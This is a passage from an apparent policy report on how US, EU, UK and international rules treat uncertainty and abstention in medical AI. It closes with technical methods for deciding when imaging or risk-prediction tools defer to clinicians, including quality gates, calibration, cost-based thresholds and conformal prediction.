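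FDA also recommends that the software or its labeling identify the required inputs and their quality requirements. The labeling should describe the data the algorithm is based on well enough for a professional to judge whether it represents their own patients. It should also describe results from validation studies, including groups in whom the algorithm's performance is untested or highly variable. This addresses uncertainty about unfamiliar patients only if the professional remembers the labeling when such a patient arrives. FDA warns against information overload and suggests putting the details that matter most to the decision first.

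None of this calls for the software to abstain. A tool can report that a creatinine result is missing and still recommend a dose, leaving the doctor to decide whether the dose is usable. This division of labor is reasonable when the doctor has time to think, but it is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated recommendations.

The advice is nonbinding, but ignoring it can make software legally a device, because software fails the fourth criterion if it does not let a professional review the basis for its recommendations. FDA gives the example of a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram and was trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The tool is a device because its developer did not adequately disclose which inputs it uses, how independent the training and validation data were, or which variables drove each recommendation. A developer who wants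 to avoid device review has good reason to disclose what the software can't determine.

The exemption also excludes software for critical, time-sensitive decisions. FDA considers that such software fails the fourth criterion because a professional is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. The agency bases this on automation bias, which it expects to be stronger in urgent situations. It says this bias can lead professionals to follow incorrect advice or fail to act because no prompt appeared. An abstention can also lead to a failure to act if staff take a missing sepsis score for a low one.

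FDA's list of regulated functions includes software that analyzes patient information to detect sepsis or stroke and alerts staff, which seems to cover alerts like those from Epic's sepsis model. It also includes software that predicts hospitalization for heart failure and software that uses hourly pulse and oxygen readings to spot a patient who is getting worse. The January 29 correction removed a reference to time-critical decisions from one passage of the guidance, but the rule under the fourth criterion remains.

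### What FDA recommends for regulated devices

A manufacturer may have to submit evidence to FDA before selling a regulated device, and how much depends on the device's risk. One common route is the 510(k) submission, which must show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. An AI product can be equivalent to a product without AI if both have the same intended use and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. In principle, a program that answers every case could reach the market by comparison with an older program that did the same.

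FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft issued on January 7, 2025, is the agency's fullest statement of what an AI submission should contain. The posted copy is still marked "Not for Implementation", and even a final version would contain only recommendations. Several parts of the draft bear on abstention.

The section on how the developer built the model covers thresholds and calibration. A reviewer needs both to interpret an accuracy figure. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, accuracy rose only because the developer had set a confidence threshold below which the model declined to answer, and that threshold is only as reliable as the model's confidence scores.

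The section on validation deals with the uncertainty of a device's output, but validation is meant to establish how well the device performs overall rather than how certain each patient's result is. When the program in the example answers every scan, its measured sensitivity is 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 77% to 91% because the test included only 100 affected patients. A buyer can use that range to judge how far to trust the 85%, though it doesn't help a doctor interpret a particular blurred scan. The draft sets no general rule that a device must show its uncertainty for each patient, so a buyer who wants this has to ask for it.

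At a November 2024 meeting on generative AI, members of FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed what manufacturers should submit. Their list included uncertainty estimates for both the data and the model, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

The draft's section on labeling covers a device's limitations and what happens when it loses an input. If a hospital laboratory renames a test and the risk model stops receiving it, the model may fill in a typical value, return "indeterminate" or keep using an old result. Staff need different instructions in each case, and they will notice a problem without being told only if the model returns "indeterminate". A hypothetical pair of devices also shows how a quality gate can affect test results.

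An appendix on transparency warns that disclosing a serious risk may not control it. This is perhaps the document's strongest argument for building abstention into a device. Even if the manual states that the imaging program is unreliable on blurred scans, the program will still read them for a doctor who never opened the manual. A quality gate would stop the program from reading those scans. But the gate may also reject scans that the program could have read, as the Thai clinics found, so the manufacturer would have to assess that risk as well.

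In its guidance on exempt software, FDA recommends telling the professional about missing data in the individual case. Oddly, its draft guidance for regulated devices, which include the riskier tools, focuses more on documenting how the product performs in general. A developer of a regulated risk model could sensibly follow both.

### The 2026 discussion paper on generative AI

Neither document fits a chatbot very well, because a chatbot can receive almost any question and can answer the same one in different ways. On August 18, 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. According to its web page, the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not convey what evidence FDA will expect in submissions. FDA also leaves open whether it would need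 new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas.

The paper's 26 questions for the public include several about risk. FDA proposes to judge each function on two scales. One is how independently the function acts, which ranges from giving general information, to directing the user, to taking action with or without a clinician's supervision. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk. Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department is high risk, even though the software takes no action itself. A system that prescribes antibiotics on its own for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke on its own.

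A standard disclaimer would not move a product down the first scale because, according to Innolitics' account, advice that directs someone to act is just as directive when it ends with "talk to your doctor". This distinction is useful when counting abstentions, since a chatbot that tells a patient to double her insulin and then suggests consulting a doctor has answered the question rather than deferred.

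Tools for patients may rank higher on the second scale because patients may not recognize an incorrect output (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). FDA would also assess whole conversations, since an exchange that begins with general information can end in specific instructions.

For evidence, FDA proposes to assess these products somewhat as medicine assesses doctors. No examiner tests a doctor on every case they might meet, and no developer can test a chatbot on every possible question. FDA would therefore look at a set of competencies, then at performance in realistic settings, then at performance in use. Sikora, Celi and Abdulnour had made much the same comparison with trainees three months earlier. Innolitics lists ten proposed elements for the first stage. Three concern safety, and all three bear on when a tool should decline or escalate:

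- **Recognizing emergencies.** Testers would look at how quickly the tool escalates as a conversation develops, and whether it resists giving too much reassurance. Both under-escalation and over-escalation count against it.
- **Staying within scope.** The tool should hold to its intended use when users try to manipulate it or a long conversation drifts. Refusing too much is also a failure.
- **Calibration, uncertainty and deferral.** False confidence about contested or outdated information counts as a safety failure.

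This goes further on abstention than anything else FDA has published on these tools. It also treats excessive caution as a harm, so a chatbot could not pass by sending everyone to the emergency department. The tests of ChatGPT Health described earlier would cover part of the first element but not the time to escalation, because each test used a single message.

Other elements address the causes of doubt. One covers whether a tool asks follow-up questions or settles on a diagnosis too early, which would have been relevant to the man who replaced his table salt with bromide. Another covers whether a tool answers consistently when testers repeat or rephrase a question. *User Beware* found this kind of inconsistency in chatbots' dosing advice.

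FDA would test the finished product in the form people will use, not just the underlying model. For the second stage, the developer could choose one of five methods, listed here from least to most rigorous: run the tool on past patient records, run it silently alongside real care, have trained actors pose as patients, ask clinicians to judge its answers on real cases, or conduct a prospective study. FDA accepts that not every device would need a prospective study.

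Where a question has no single correct answer, the paper suggests comparing the tool with the consensus of a clinician panel or with a typical clinician. For abstention, this would mean asking whether a typical doctor would have admitted doubt about the same case. This standard is sensible but noisy, given how often clinicians disagreed in the psychiatric triage test.

### Less evidence before launch, more monitoring after it

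The paper also raises the possibility of accepting "greater premarket uncertainty" about a product's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors it closely after launch. Monitoring could include repeating the original tests, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and checking for gradual changes in performance. Innolitics calls this the paper's most important idea, arguing that a study before launch tests one version of a model at one moment and can bankrupt a small company. Innolitics isn't neutral, because it sells regulatory services to developers and had lobbied FDA for this approach since 2024.

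Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that third-party models may influence a device's refusal behavior. This suggests that how readily a chatbot says "I don't know" can change when the supplier updates the underlying model. A test from before the update would then be a poor guide to the tool patients are now using. FDA asks how manufacturers could detect such changes and respond to them. It also suggests that model suppliers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, including known failures in health care and commitments to give notice of updates.

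But monitoring finds a problem after patients have encountered it, and it catches frequent errors more reliably than rare ones. A reviewer who samples 500 conversations a month will probably notice a tool that refuses one question in five. If the same tool misses one emergency in every 10,000 conversations, the reviewer would expect to see a missed emergency about once every 20 months. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that FDA has been reluctant to accept premarket uncertainty in the past, and that some of the monitoring ideas may require new legal authority.

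According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA's discussion paper does not specify how much evidence each level of risk would require or how the two scales relate to the three existing classes of medical device. The list of elements also does not set how many unnecessary referrals would be acceptable to prevent one missed emergency. Covington expects that formal policy could take several months to years. FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices appeared in 2019, an action plan followed in 2021, and the main guidance documents came years later.

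### What commenters told FDA

The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* counted more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) gives the most detailed industry position on escalation. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device manufacturers and model developers, supports the two scales in principle. It wants FDA to weigh the harm of sending people to care they don't need alongside the harm of failing to send people who need it. It also asks for objective criteria and worked examples, because two manufacturers could otherwise place similar products at different points on the same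 scale. Small differences in wording could then lead to large differences in regulation, and companies might design products to fit the categories.

The Chamber disagrees with FDA's suggestion that a tool is riskier simply because patients use it, and this disagreement affects how a tool should handle doubt. The Chamber argues that software that prepares questions for a future appointment poses much less risk than software that recommends changing a drug dose today. That is true, but a patient who receives a wrong answer at home still has nobody to check it, which is the concern behind FDA's suggestion. A fair compromise, close to what the Chamber proposes, would be to look at what happens between the tool's output and the decision.

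It also objects to the word "competency", on the grounds that it implies a general, human-like ability. It favors tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognizing when to escalate, with a statement of where the system performs reliably, where it does not and what uncertainties remain. That would be more useful to a hospital than an overall pass, because a single competency score would hide differences between tasks. ChatGPT Health, for example, was good at recognizing a stroke and poor at recognizing worsening asthma. In practice the two positions are fairly close, since FDA's ten elements already divide competence into parts.

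The American Medical Association called for risk-based regulation of clinical AI that would protect patients and support responsible innovation. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups also want the FDA to hold developers responsible for how these devices perform.

### Transparency rules for health records

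Hospitals can also learn about a model through the federal rules for electronic health records, which are separate from device law. ONC, an office of the US health department, certifies health record software, and hospitals need certified software to take full part in some Medicare programs. ONC's HTI-1 regulation, published in January 2024, requires certified products to give users information about the predictive models that the software's developer supplies. Unlike FDA's guidance, this rule is binding, but only on developers of certified health record software.

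The rule lists 31 items of information about a predictive model. They include its intended use, the patients and settings for which users should be cautious, its known limitations, how it was tested on outside data, and how the developer monitors it over time. A hospital considering a sepsis model could use them to check whether the developer had tested it on patients like its own. The list does not include coverage, so a developer could provide every item without disclosing that its model gives no score to a third of patients.

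In December 2025 the same office proposed removing these requirements, often called the "model card" provisions, as part of a wider deregulatory proposal known as HTI-5. The 2024 requirements stand unless the agency issues a final rule removing them, so a hospital should check the rule's status before relying on it. A hospital can also write the same disclosures into its contract with the vendor. The contract can add coverage (the share of cases the tool answers) and the reasons for abstention, which neither the 2024 rule nor the proposed one would require.

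### Consumer chatbots outside device review

In its decision support guidance, FDA considers software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers to be a device. This would seem to cover a chatbot that tells a woman with chest pain whether to call an ambulance. But the legal definition of a device depends on what the maker intends the product to do, and makers of general-purpose chatbots can state, as OpenAI does, that they don't intend their products for diagnosis or treatment.

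As a matter of policy, FDA also does not enforce device requirements for some low-risk software. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026), another law firm's summary, notes that the agency kept this policy for low-risk wellness products when it revised its guidance on them in January 2026. The policy may cover an app that encourages better sleep. Few people would put advice about chest pain in the same category, but a single chatbot can give both kinds of advice.

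FDA acknowledges in the discussion paper that some uses of generative AI in health care may lie outside its device oversight, but, as Covington points out, it does not explain which features would make a product a device. Developers therefore still lack an answer to their first question, which is whether their product is a device.

MedTech Dive reported that consumer tools were multiplying while no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, but there appears to be at least one exception. Innolitics reports that FDA cleared a product from UpDoc through the 510(k) route on December 23, 2025. The product has a narrow function and works under a clinician's supervision. A language model handles the conversation, and a fixed protocol runs underneath it. This design makes abstention fairly easy to specify and test, because the developer can write down when the protocol stops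 and hands the patient to a clinician.

General-purpose chatbots have no such list of conditions, and many more people use them. If FDA does not treat a chatbot as a device, its maker doesn't have to file device injury reports or show the agency how often the chatbot misses emergencies or refers people unnecessarily. The maker can still test for these errors and decide how much of the results to publish.

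## What European, British and international bodies ask for

The European Union has gone further than the United States in turning advice about AI's limits into law. Its AI Act will require makers of most diagnostic AI to disclose what their tools can't do and to design tools that people can oversee. These duties don't apply to medical devices until August 2028, and none specifies when a tool should decline to answer. Britain still regulates medical software under rules from 2002, and the main international documents are voluntary.

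### Two EU laws for one tool

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since 2021, covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose. It sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally at least class IIa, and higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. An independent assessor called a notified body must check devices in class IIa or above before they go on sale.

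The imaging program in the knee replacement case looks for blood clots on CT scans, so a notified body has to assess it. That also makes it "high-risk" under the AI Act. In MDCG (2025), the Medical Device Coordination Group, which represents national governments, and the EU's AI Board explain how the Act interacts with medical device law. A medical AI system is high-risk if it is a device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body has to assess it. The high-risk label doesn't move the program into a higher device class.

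The program's maker has to comply with both the MDR and the AI Act, but it can use one set of technical documents and follow the device assessment procedure. The MDR covers clinical safety and performance, and the AI Act adds AI-specific duties such as automatic logging and human oversight. This guidance isn't binding and doesn't represent the European Commission's official position.

The MDR affects abstention even without the AI Act. It requires makers to reduce risks first through safe design, then through protective measures such as alarms, and only then through warnings. A maker that could build a quality gate to catch blurred scans would therefore struggle to justify relying on a warning in the manual. The maker also has to assess the risks of the gate itself.

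Some tools fall outside this arrangement. Under certain conditions, hospitals can build devices for their own patients, and MDCG does not count these in-house devices as high-risk by this route. A general-purpose chatbot whose maker claims no medical purpose is not a medical device. According to the European Commission, providers have had to make sure since August 2, 2026 that people know when they are interacting with an AI, but this disclosure does not show patients how reliable the answers are.

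### Information for users

Article 13 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to come with clear and complete instructions for use. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* lists everything the instructions must contain, including several items that matter for abstention. The right-hand column shows one way a maker could apply these items to the clot program.

| Article 13 item | Possible content for the clot program |
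|---|---|
| Accuracy, and foreseeable circumstances that affect it | Sensitivity, and how far it falls when patients can't hold their breath |
| Specifications for input data, when appropriate | The image quality below which the program rejects a scan |
| Performance for specific groups, when appropriate | Results for patients who have just had surgery |
| Information for interpreting the output, where applicable | A statement that "image quality insufficient" does not mean "no clot" |
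| Human oversight measures | Who should read a rejected scan |
| How to collect and interpret logs, where relevant | How to count rejections by scanner and by ward |

Like the US transparency rule for health record software, this list omits coverage. A notified body might object that instructions without coverage are incomplete, but it would be relying on a general word in the law rather than a specific requirement.

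The Act also leaves it slightly unclear whether an abstention counts as an "output". Its examples are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions, and "indeterminate" is not obviously any of these. But the list is open-ended, and staff have to act on the message either way, so a cautious maker would explain abstentions in the instructions.

### Human oversight

Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, makers must enable the people overseeing a system to stay aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency the article calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limitations, spot anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

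Most human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act depends on a person noticing that something is wrong. A doctor can override a confident error but may see no reason to. A tool that abstains flags the doubtful case for the doctor, which is a more practical safeguard when the tool can detect that its output is uncertain. Article 14 allows makers to build oversight measures into the system, and abstention could be one of them, though the article doesn't require it.

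It is also unclear how anyone would check that a doctor is "aware" of automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes setting clear standards for effective oversight as an unsolved problem. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) question whether the law should require only awareness rather than regulate the risk directly. Their concern seems justified, since a training slide about automation bias would do little to help a tired doctor reading scans at night.

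The right to override an output is hard to apply when a program abstains. Article 14 lets overseers disregard or reverse an output, which could support an "analyze anyway" button for a nurse who thinks a rejected eye photograph is readable. But the program would then be analyzing a kind of image that its developers may never have tested it on. Sending the photograph to a specialist would respect the nurse's judgment with less risk of a confident error.

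Article 14 also requires a way to stop the system that leaves it in a "safe state". The safe state depends on the task. MDCG warns that a highly autonomous surgical robot should not allow human intervention at a critical moment if this would put the patient at risk. A sepsis model that stops showing any output may not be in a safe state either.

The Act comes closest to requiring deferral through the instructions for use. A maker can specify oversight measures for the hospital to carry out, such as having a radiologist read every rejected scan within an hour. Article 26, reproduced in EduVerse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, requires hospitals to take measures to ensure that they use high-risk systems according to those instructions. The handover then becomes the hospital's duty, but only if the maker wrote it down. The EU's Product Liability Directive partly covers compensation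 for patients harmed by a missed handover.

### Accuracy

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout a system's life. The maker has to declare the accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it, but the article sets no minimum and does not mention calibration. It lists fail-safe plans as one way of coping with faults, and returning "indeterminate" when a laboratory feed breaks would be a reasonable example.

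MDCG points to a more useful provision elsewhere in the Act, which requires makers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. For a tool that abstains, these should include the confidence threshold. A maker that chose the threshold after seeing the test results could pick the one that gave the best accuracy figure.

Technical standards are meant to fill in much of this detail. European standards bodies were behind schedule in writing them, which was one of the main reasons lawmakers decided to postpone the rules.

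### Which date applies to medical devices

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) left the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 15 alone but changed when they start to apply. The National Law Review reports that the amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026. It sets two dates for high-risk systems:

- **December 2, 2027** for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring.
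- **August 2, 2028** for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, listed in Annex I. This is the date for medical devices that need a notified body. It was previously August 2, 2027.

Emergency triage tools can fall under both Annex I and Annex III, because Annex III covers systems for triaging emergency patients and a triage tool may also be a medical device. MDCG thinks Annex I alone should apply to these tools, which suggests the 2028 date. A triage model that a hospital builds for its own use may be high-risk only under Annex III, so it would probably face the earlier date. MDCG's guidance was written a year before the Omnibus, so it is not a reliable source for dates.

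A company that lawfully sells the first copy of its clot program in the EU before August 2, 2028 can keep selling the same model afterward without meeting the new high-risk requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A private hospital could therefore buy the program in 2031 without getting the disclosures that Article 13 requires. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030, a deadline that may also apply to systems for public hospitals.

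It is unclear whether adjusting an abstention threshold would count as a significant design change. Suppose an update makes the program reject 30% of scans instead of 15%. The model is the same, but twice as many patients need another scan or a human reading. A hospital would want to know about that change whether or not it made the Act apply.

The EU may also narrow these duties before they apply. By August 2, 2027, the Commission has to specify which AI Act requirements it will limit where device law offers equal or better protection, and Articles 13 to 15 are eligible. A separate revision of the MDR could go further. *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing, explains that the Commission has proposed making device law the primary framework for medical AI. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* shows that the industry now sees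 this revision as its main chance to resolve the overlap, after the Council insisted on keeping parallel requirements in the Omnibus. The Council of the European Union reports that Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027.

Some requirements don't apply until 2028, but the amended Act already requires hospitals to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Hospitals needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Explaining what a tool's abstentions mean would be a sensible part of that training.

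### Britain's position on chatbots and transcription tools

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical software in England, Scotland and Wales under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, while EU device law applies in Northern Ireland. As in the EU and the United States, regulation depends mainly on what the maker intends the software to do.

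MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) applies this test to tools that listen to consultations and draft notes. A tool is a medical device if it suggests diagnoses or treatments, or orders tests without a clinician's approval, but not if it only transcribes or summarizes for a clinician to review. Reminding the clinician about potentially missing data does not make a tool a device, so developers can include this modest form of "I don't know" without a device assessment.

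According to the MHRA, a disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" does not keep a product outside the rules if the maker states or implies medical claims elsewhere, including in advertising. The agency also expects makers to consider what a reasonable user would expect of the product. On this reasoning, a company that promotes a chatbot for assessing symptoms would have trouble using a disclaimer to avoid device law, though a general-purpose chatbot with no medical claims could still fall outside it.

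The guidance ranks warnings as the weakest way to reduce risk, and it applies this to hallucination, the tendency of generative AI to produce false information. If a tool mishears a drug dose, it might fill in a plausible number and warn the clinician to check everything, or it might leave a marked gap. The gap fits the MHRA's order of preference better and gives the clinician a specific thing to check.

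Many of these tools fall outside device law, so the MHRA's expectations don't bind their makers. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that the guidance dismayed doctors and patient advocates, who argue that it leaves doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. *AVT* (2026), by the law firm Mills & Reeve, notes that England's health safety investigator opened an investigation at about the same time. A clinician reviewing a fluent summary is also poorly placed to spot anything the tool left out.

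The MHRA has been studying language models in its AI Airlock, a program that uses real products to investigate regulatory problems. The *AI Airlock Scope of Intended Purpose Simulation Report* observes that a manufacturer's intent doesn't always determine what a language model produces, especially without guardrails. This weakens any regulatory system based on intended purpose. A manufacturer may intend its AI scribe never to suggest a diagnosis, but testing is needed to show whether the scribe declines when a doctor asks for one.

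NHS rules address abstention indirectly. England's clinical safety standards require manufacturers (DCB0129) and health care organizations (DCB0160) to log hazards and record how they control them. The standards don't prescribe confidence scores or an escalation route. But the risk that staff will mistake a missing score for a low one belongs in such a log, and the control could be an alert to a named nurse.

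### The UK's national commission

The MHRA set up a commission of clinicians, regulators and AI experts in September 2025 to advise on a new framework. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). People content with the rules are less likely to answer such a call, so the figure is a poor measure of general opinion.

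The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations on September 10. They include a staged rollout for new tools and continuous monitoring, according to MLex's *AI in UK healthcare needs slow rollout and close monitoring, report says* (2026). The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* also lists public access to safety information and tougher powers to protect patients. The recommendations have no legal force, and the government had not yet responded when the Commission published them.

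Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* compares the staged approach to the plates that learner drivers display in Britain. The approach resembles the trainee standard that Sikora, Celi and Abdulnour proposed. The early stage would be a good time to measure abstention, because rejection rates depend on local cameras, lighting and patients. A few months in several ordinary clinics could have revealed the problem with the Thai eye program before a wider launch. The NHS has already tried something similar with a skin cancer detection system, which received a conditional recommendation for three years of use while researchers collect more evidence, according to the NHS's *Latest news*.

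### The World Health Organization and the joint principles

The World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on large multimodal models in January 2024. These models can handle several types of data, such as text and images, and power many current chatbots. In the guidance, the WHO makes more than 40 non-binding recommendations to governments, developers and health care providers. It warns that the models can produce false or incomplete statements, and that automation bias may lead clinicians and patients to overlook errors or leave difficult choices to a machine.

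The WHO recommends designing models for well-defined tasks, with the accuracy and reliability those tasks need. It also recommends independent audits, after release, of models used on a large scale, with results broken down by type of user. Such an audit could reveal that a chatbot sends older people to the emergency department far more often than their symptoms justify, which might not show up in an average across all users. But the guidance sets no threshold for when a model should hand a patient over.

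The FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA published ten principles for good machine learning practice in 2021. One recommends judging the performance of the human and the AI as a team rather than the model in isolation. This may be the most useful idea in these documents for abstention. In the earlier example, the program found 57 of 100 clots and gave no answer on another 40. Its accuracy on the scans it answered is 95% whether or not anyone reads the scans it set aside. But if radiologists read those scans and find 36 of the 40 clots, the team finds 93 clots instead of 57.

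The same three regulators added principles on transparency in 2024. They recommend telling users about a device's limitations, including known failure modes and gaps in the data, and giving users information at the point in their workflow where they need it. For example, a ward nurse would see "creatinine result missing" on the screen.

### The documents compared

| Body and document | Legal force | On uncertainty | On handing over to a person |
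|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Medical Device Regulation | Binding now | Makers must reduce risks by design before relying on warnings | No general rule for abstentions |
| EU, AI Act | Binding on most AI medical devices from August 2, 2028 | Makers must disclose limitations and accuracy, but not coverage | People must be able to override or stop the tool, which has no general duty to defer |
| MDCG and AI Board, joint guidance | Not binding | Makers should test against metrics and thresholds set in advance | Treats human oversight as a way to control risk |
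| MHRA, transcription guidance | Not binding, but interprets binding regulations | Makers should address hallucination by design before using warnings | Tools that act without a clinician's review are devices |
| NHS England, clinical safety standards | Mandatory for the NHS in England | Organizations must log hazards, with no specific rule on confidence | Organizations choose and record their own controls |
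| UK national commission, recommendations | Advisory | Recommends continuous monitoring | Found that public support depends on human oversight |
| WHO, guidance on large multimodal models | Not binding | Warns of false and incomplete statements | Warns against leaving difficult choices to a model, but sets no threshold |
| FDA, Health Canada and MHRA, machine learning principles | Not binding | Users should know the acceptable inputs and known limitations | Recommends judging the human and the AI as a team |
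| FDA, Health Canada and MHRA, transparency principles | Not binding | Users should know about failure modes and gaps in the data | Recommends giving information when the user needs it |

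## Deciding when an imaging or risk-prediction tool should decline

None of these laws and guidelines specifies when a tool should answer and when it should abstain. The developer has to decide which inputs to reject, how to detect patients unlike those in the training data, whether the tool's scores can be treated as probabilities, and which scores should make the tool abstain. The hospital then needs enough staff to handle the cases the tool declines.

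### Screening the input

A quality check comes first because most models will produce a score for almost anything, including a blurred scan or an abdominal X-ray filed as a chest X-ray. Some checks need no AI, such as reading the file's labels to confirm the body part, or rejecting a potassium level of 45 entered into a risk model as a probable typing error for 4.5. Detecting blur or a cut-off lung usually takes a trained model. The AIX-COVNET Collaboration's *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) describes a system that combines traditional and AI methods, developed and tested with data from 39 centers in seven countries. That breadth matters because a check tuned on one hospital's scanner may reject ordinary images from another's.

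The image-quality threshold should depend on the model's accuracy, not on how good the image looks. A developer can run the model on images of varying quality with known diagnoses and find where accuracy starts to fall. Checking image quality at the scanner also helps, because staff can repeat a blurred scan in a few minutes while the patient is still there, but may need to book another appointment once the patient has gone home.

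### Recognizing unfamiliar patients

A sharp scan can still come from a patient unlike anyone in the training data. Simple rules handle the obvious cases, such as a child's scan sent to a program for adults. For the rest, developers use statistical methods to estimate how far a patient is from the patients in the training data. Kompa and colleagues explain that in the simplest kind of regression, the margin of error grows with the squared distance between the new patient's value and the training average.

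Deep learning models need a less direct approach. In ensembling, the developer trains several networks on the same data and measures how much their predictions for a patient differ. Monte Carlo dropout produces a similar range of predictions from one network by repeating the prediction with different random parts switched off. Kompa and colleagues report that both methods are easy to add and give good uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar data. But networks trained on the same data can share the same weaknesses, so they may agree on a wrong answer.

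Checking patients one at a time can also miss a small change that affects all of them, because no single scan has to look odd. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography program on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The program caught 54% of cancers, compared with 44% for the first human reader. The researchers then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect care, and found that the data had shifted enough to require a new threshold. A developer should therefore compare the distribution of scores at each new site with the distribution in the original tests.

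### Checking the score

The next choice, the zone of abstention, depends on calibration, which is hard to check at low risks. If the tool gives 1,000 patients a 1% risk and ten of them have the disease, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. A developer who wants to clear patients below 1% therefore needs many more low-risk patients in the test data than they would need to estimate overall accuracy.

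A model can also lose its calibration when it is used in a new setting. A clot model calibrated in an emergency department where 10% of patients have clots will probably overstate the risk on a ward where 2% do. The usual fix is to fit a simple curve that converts the model's scores into the rates seen locally. This corrects the probabilities without changing how patients rank.

### The cost rule

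Once the score is a reliable probability, the tool can compare the expected loss from each action. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease. Suppose the loss is 100 for a miss, 5 for a false alarm and 1 for handing the case to a radiologist. Only the ratios between these losses affect the decision.

| Action | Expected cost | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the patient | *p* × cost of a miss | 100*p* |
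| Flag the patient | (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm | 5(1 − *p*) |
| Defer to a radiologist | cost of deferral | 1 |

The tool should take whichever action has the lowest expected loss. Deferring has a loss of 1, so the tool should clear a patient when 100*p* is less than 1 (a probability below 1%), flag a patient when 5(1 − *p*) is less than 1 (a probability above 80%), and defer everyone in between.

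If radiologists are scarce and the penalty for deferral doubles to 2, the deferral zone shrinks to predicted risks between 2% and 60%. At a penalty of about 4.8 the zone disappears, because at every risk level either clearing or flagging the case is then at least as good as deferring.

The abstention zone is lopsided because the penalty for a miss is 20 times the penalty for a false alarm. A patient with a 5% risk goes to a radiologist even though the tool's confidence that she is healthy is 95%. A simpler rule, such as abstaining whenever confidence is below 90%, would clear her. It would also clear a patient with a 10% risk, for an expected penalty of 10, compared with 1 for deferral. Few medical decisions have equally harmful errors, but the version of the rule in Kompa and colleagues gives every wrong answer the same penalty, which leads to this kind of single confidence cutoff.

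People will disagree about how to weigh errors against declining to answer, and patients may weigh them differently from hospitals. A developer can instead set a target, such as missing no more than one case in every 1,000 patients cleared, and have the tool answer for as many patients as the target allows. Kompa and colleagues note that a rule of either kind can be converted into the other, so choosing a target also implies a way of weighing errors against declining.

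The expected loss from deferral has to include the radiologist's errors. Suppose the radiologist misses 10% of patients with disease and wrongly flags 5% of those without it. The expected loss from deferral is then 1 + 10*p* + 0.25(1 − *p*). The lower limit rises only from 1% to 1.4%, but the upper limit falls from 80% to about 25%. Above the upper limit, sending the patient straight for a definitive test is safer than asking a radiologist who might wrongly clear her. This assumes that the radiologist's error rates are the same at every score and that a flag leads to a definitive test. If flagged scans go to the same radiologist instead, flagging and deferring are almost the same action.

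### Sets of answers with a guaranteed hit rate

The cost rule fails if the probabilities are wrong. Conformal prediction, also called conformal inference, can use even poorly calibrated scores to build sets of answers that include the correct one at a chosen rate.

To build sets of possible diagnoses that include the true one for 95% of patients, the developer sets aside perhaps 1,000 patients with known diagnoses whom the model did not train on. Each patient's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis, so a higher score means a worse prediction. The developer then finds the score that 95% of these patients fall at or below. If that score is 0.93, the set for each new patient will include every diagnosis with a probability of at least 7%. A patient with a 3% chance of a clot gets the set "no clot". A patient with a 30% chance gets both answers, and the tool can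 defer her case.

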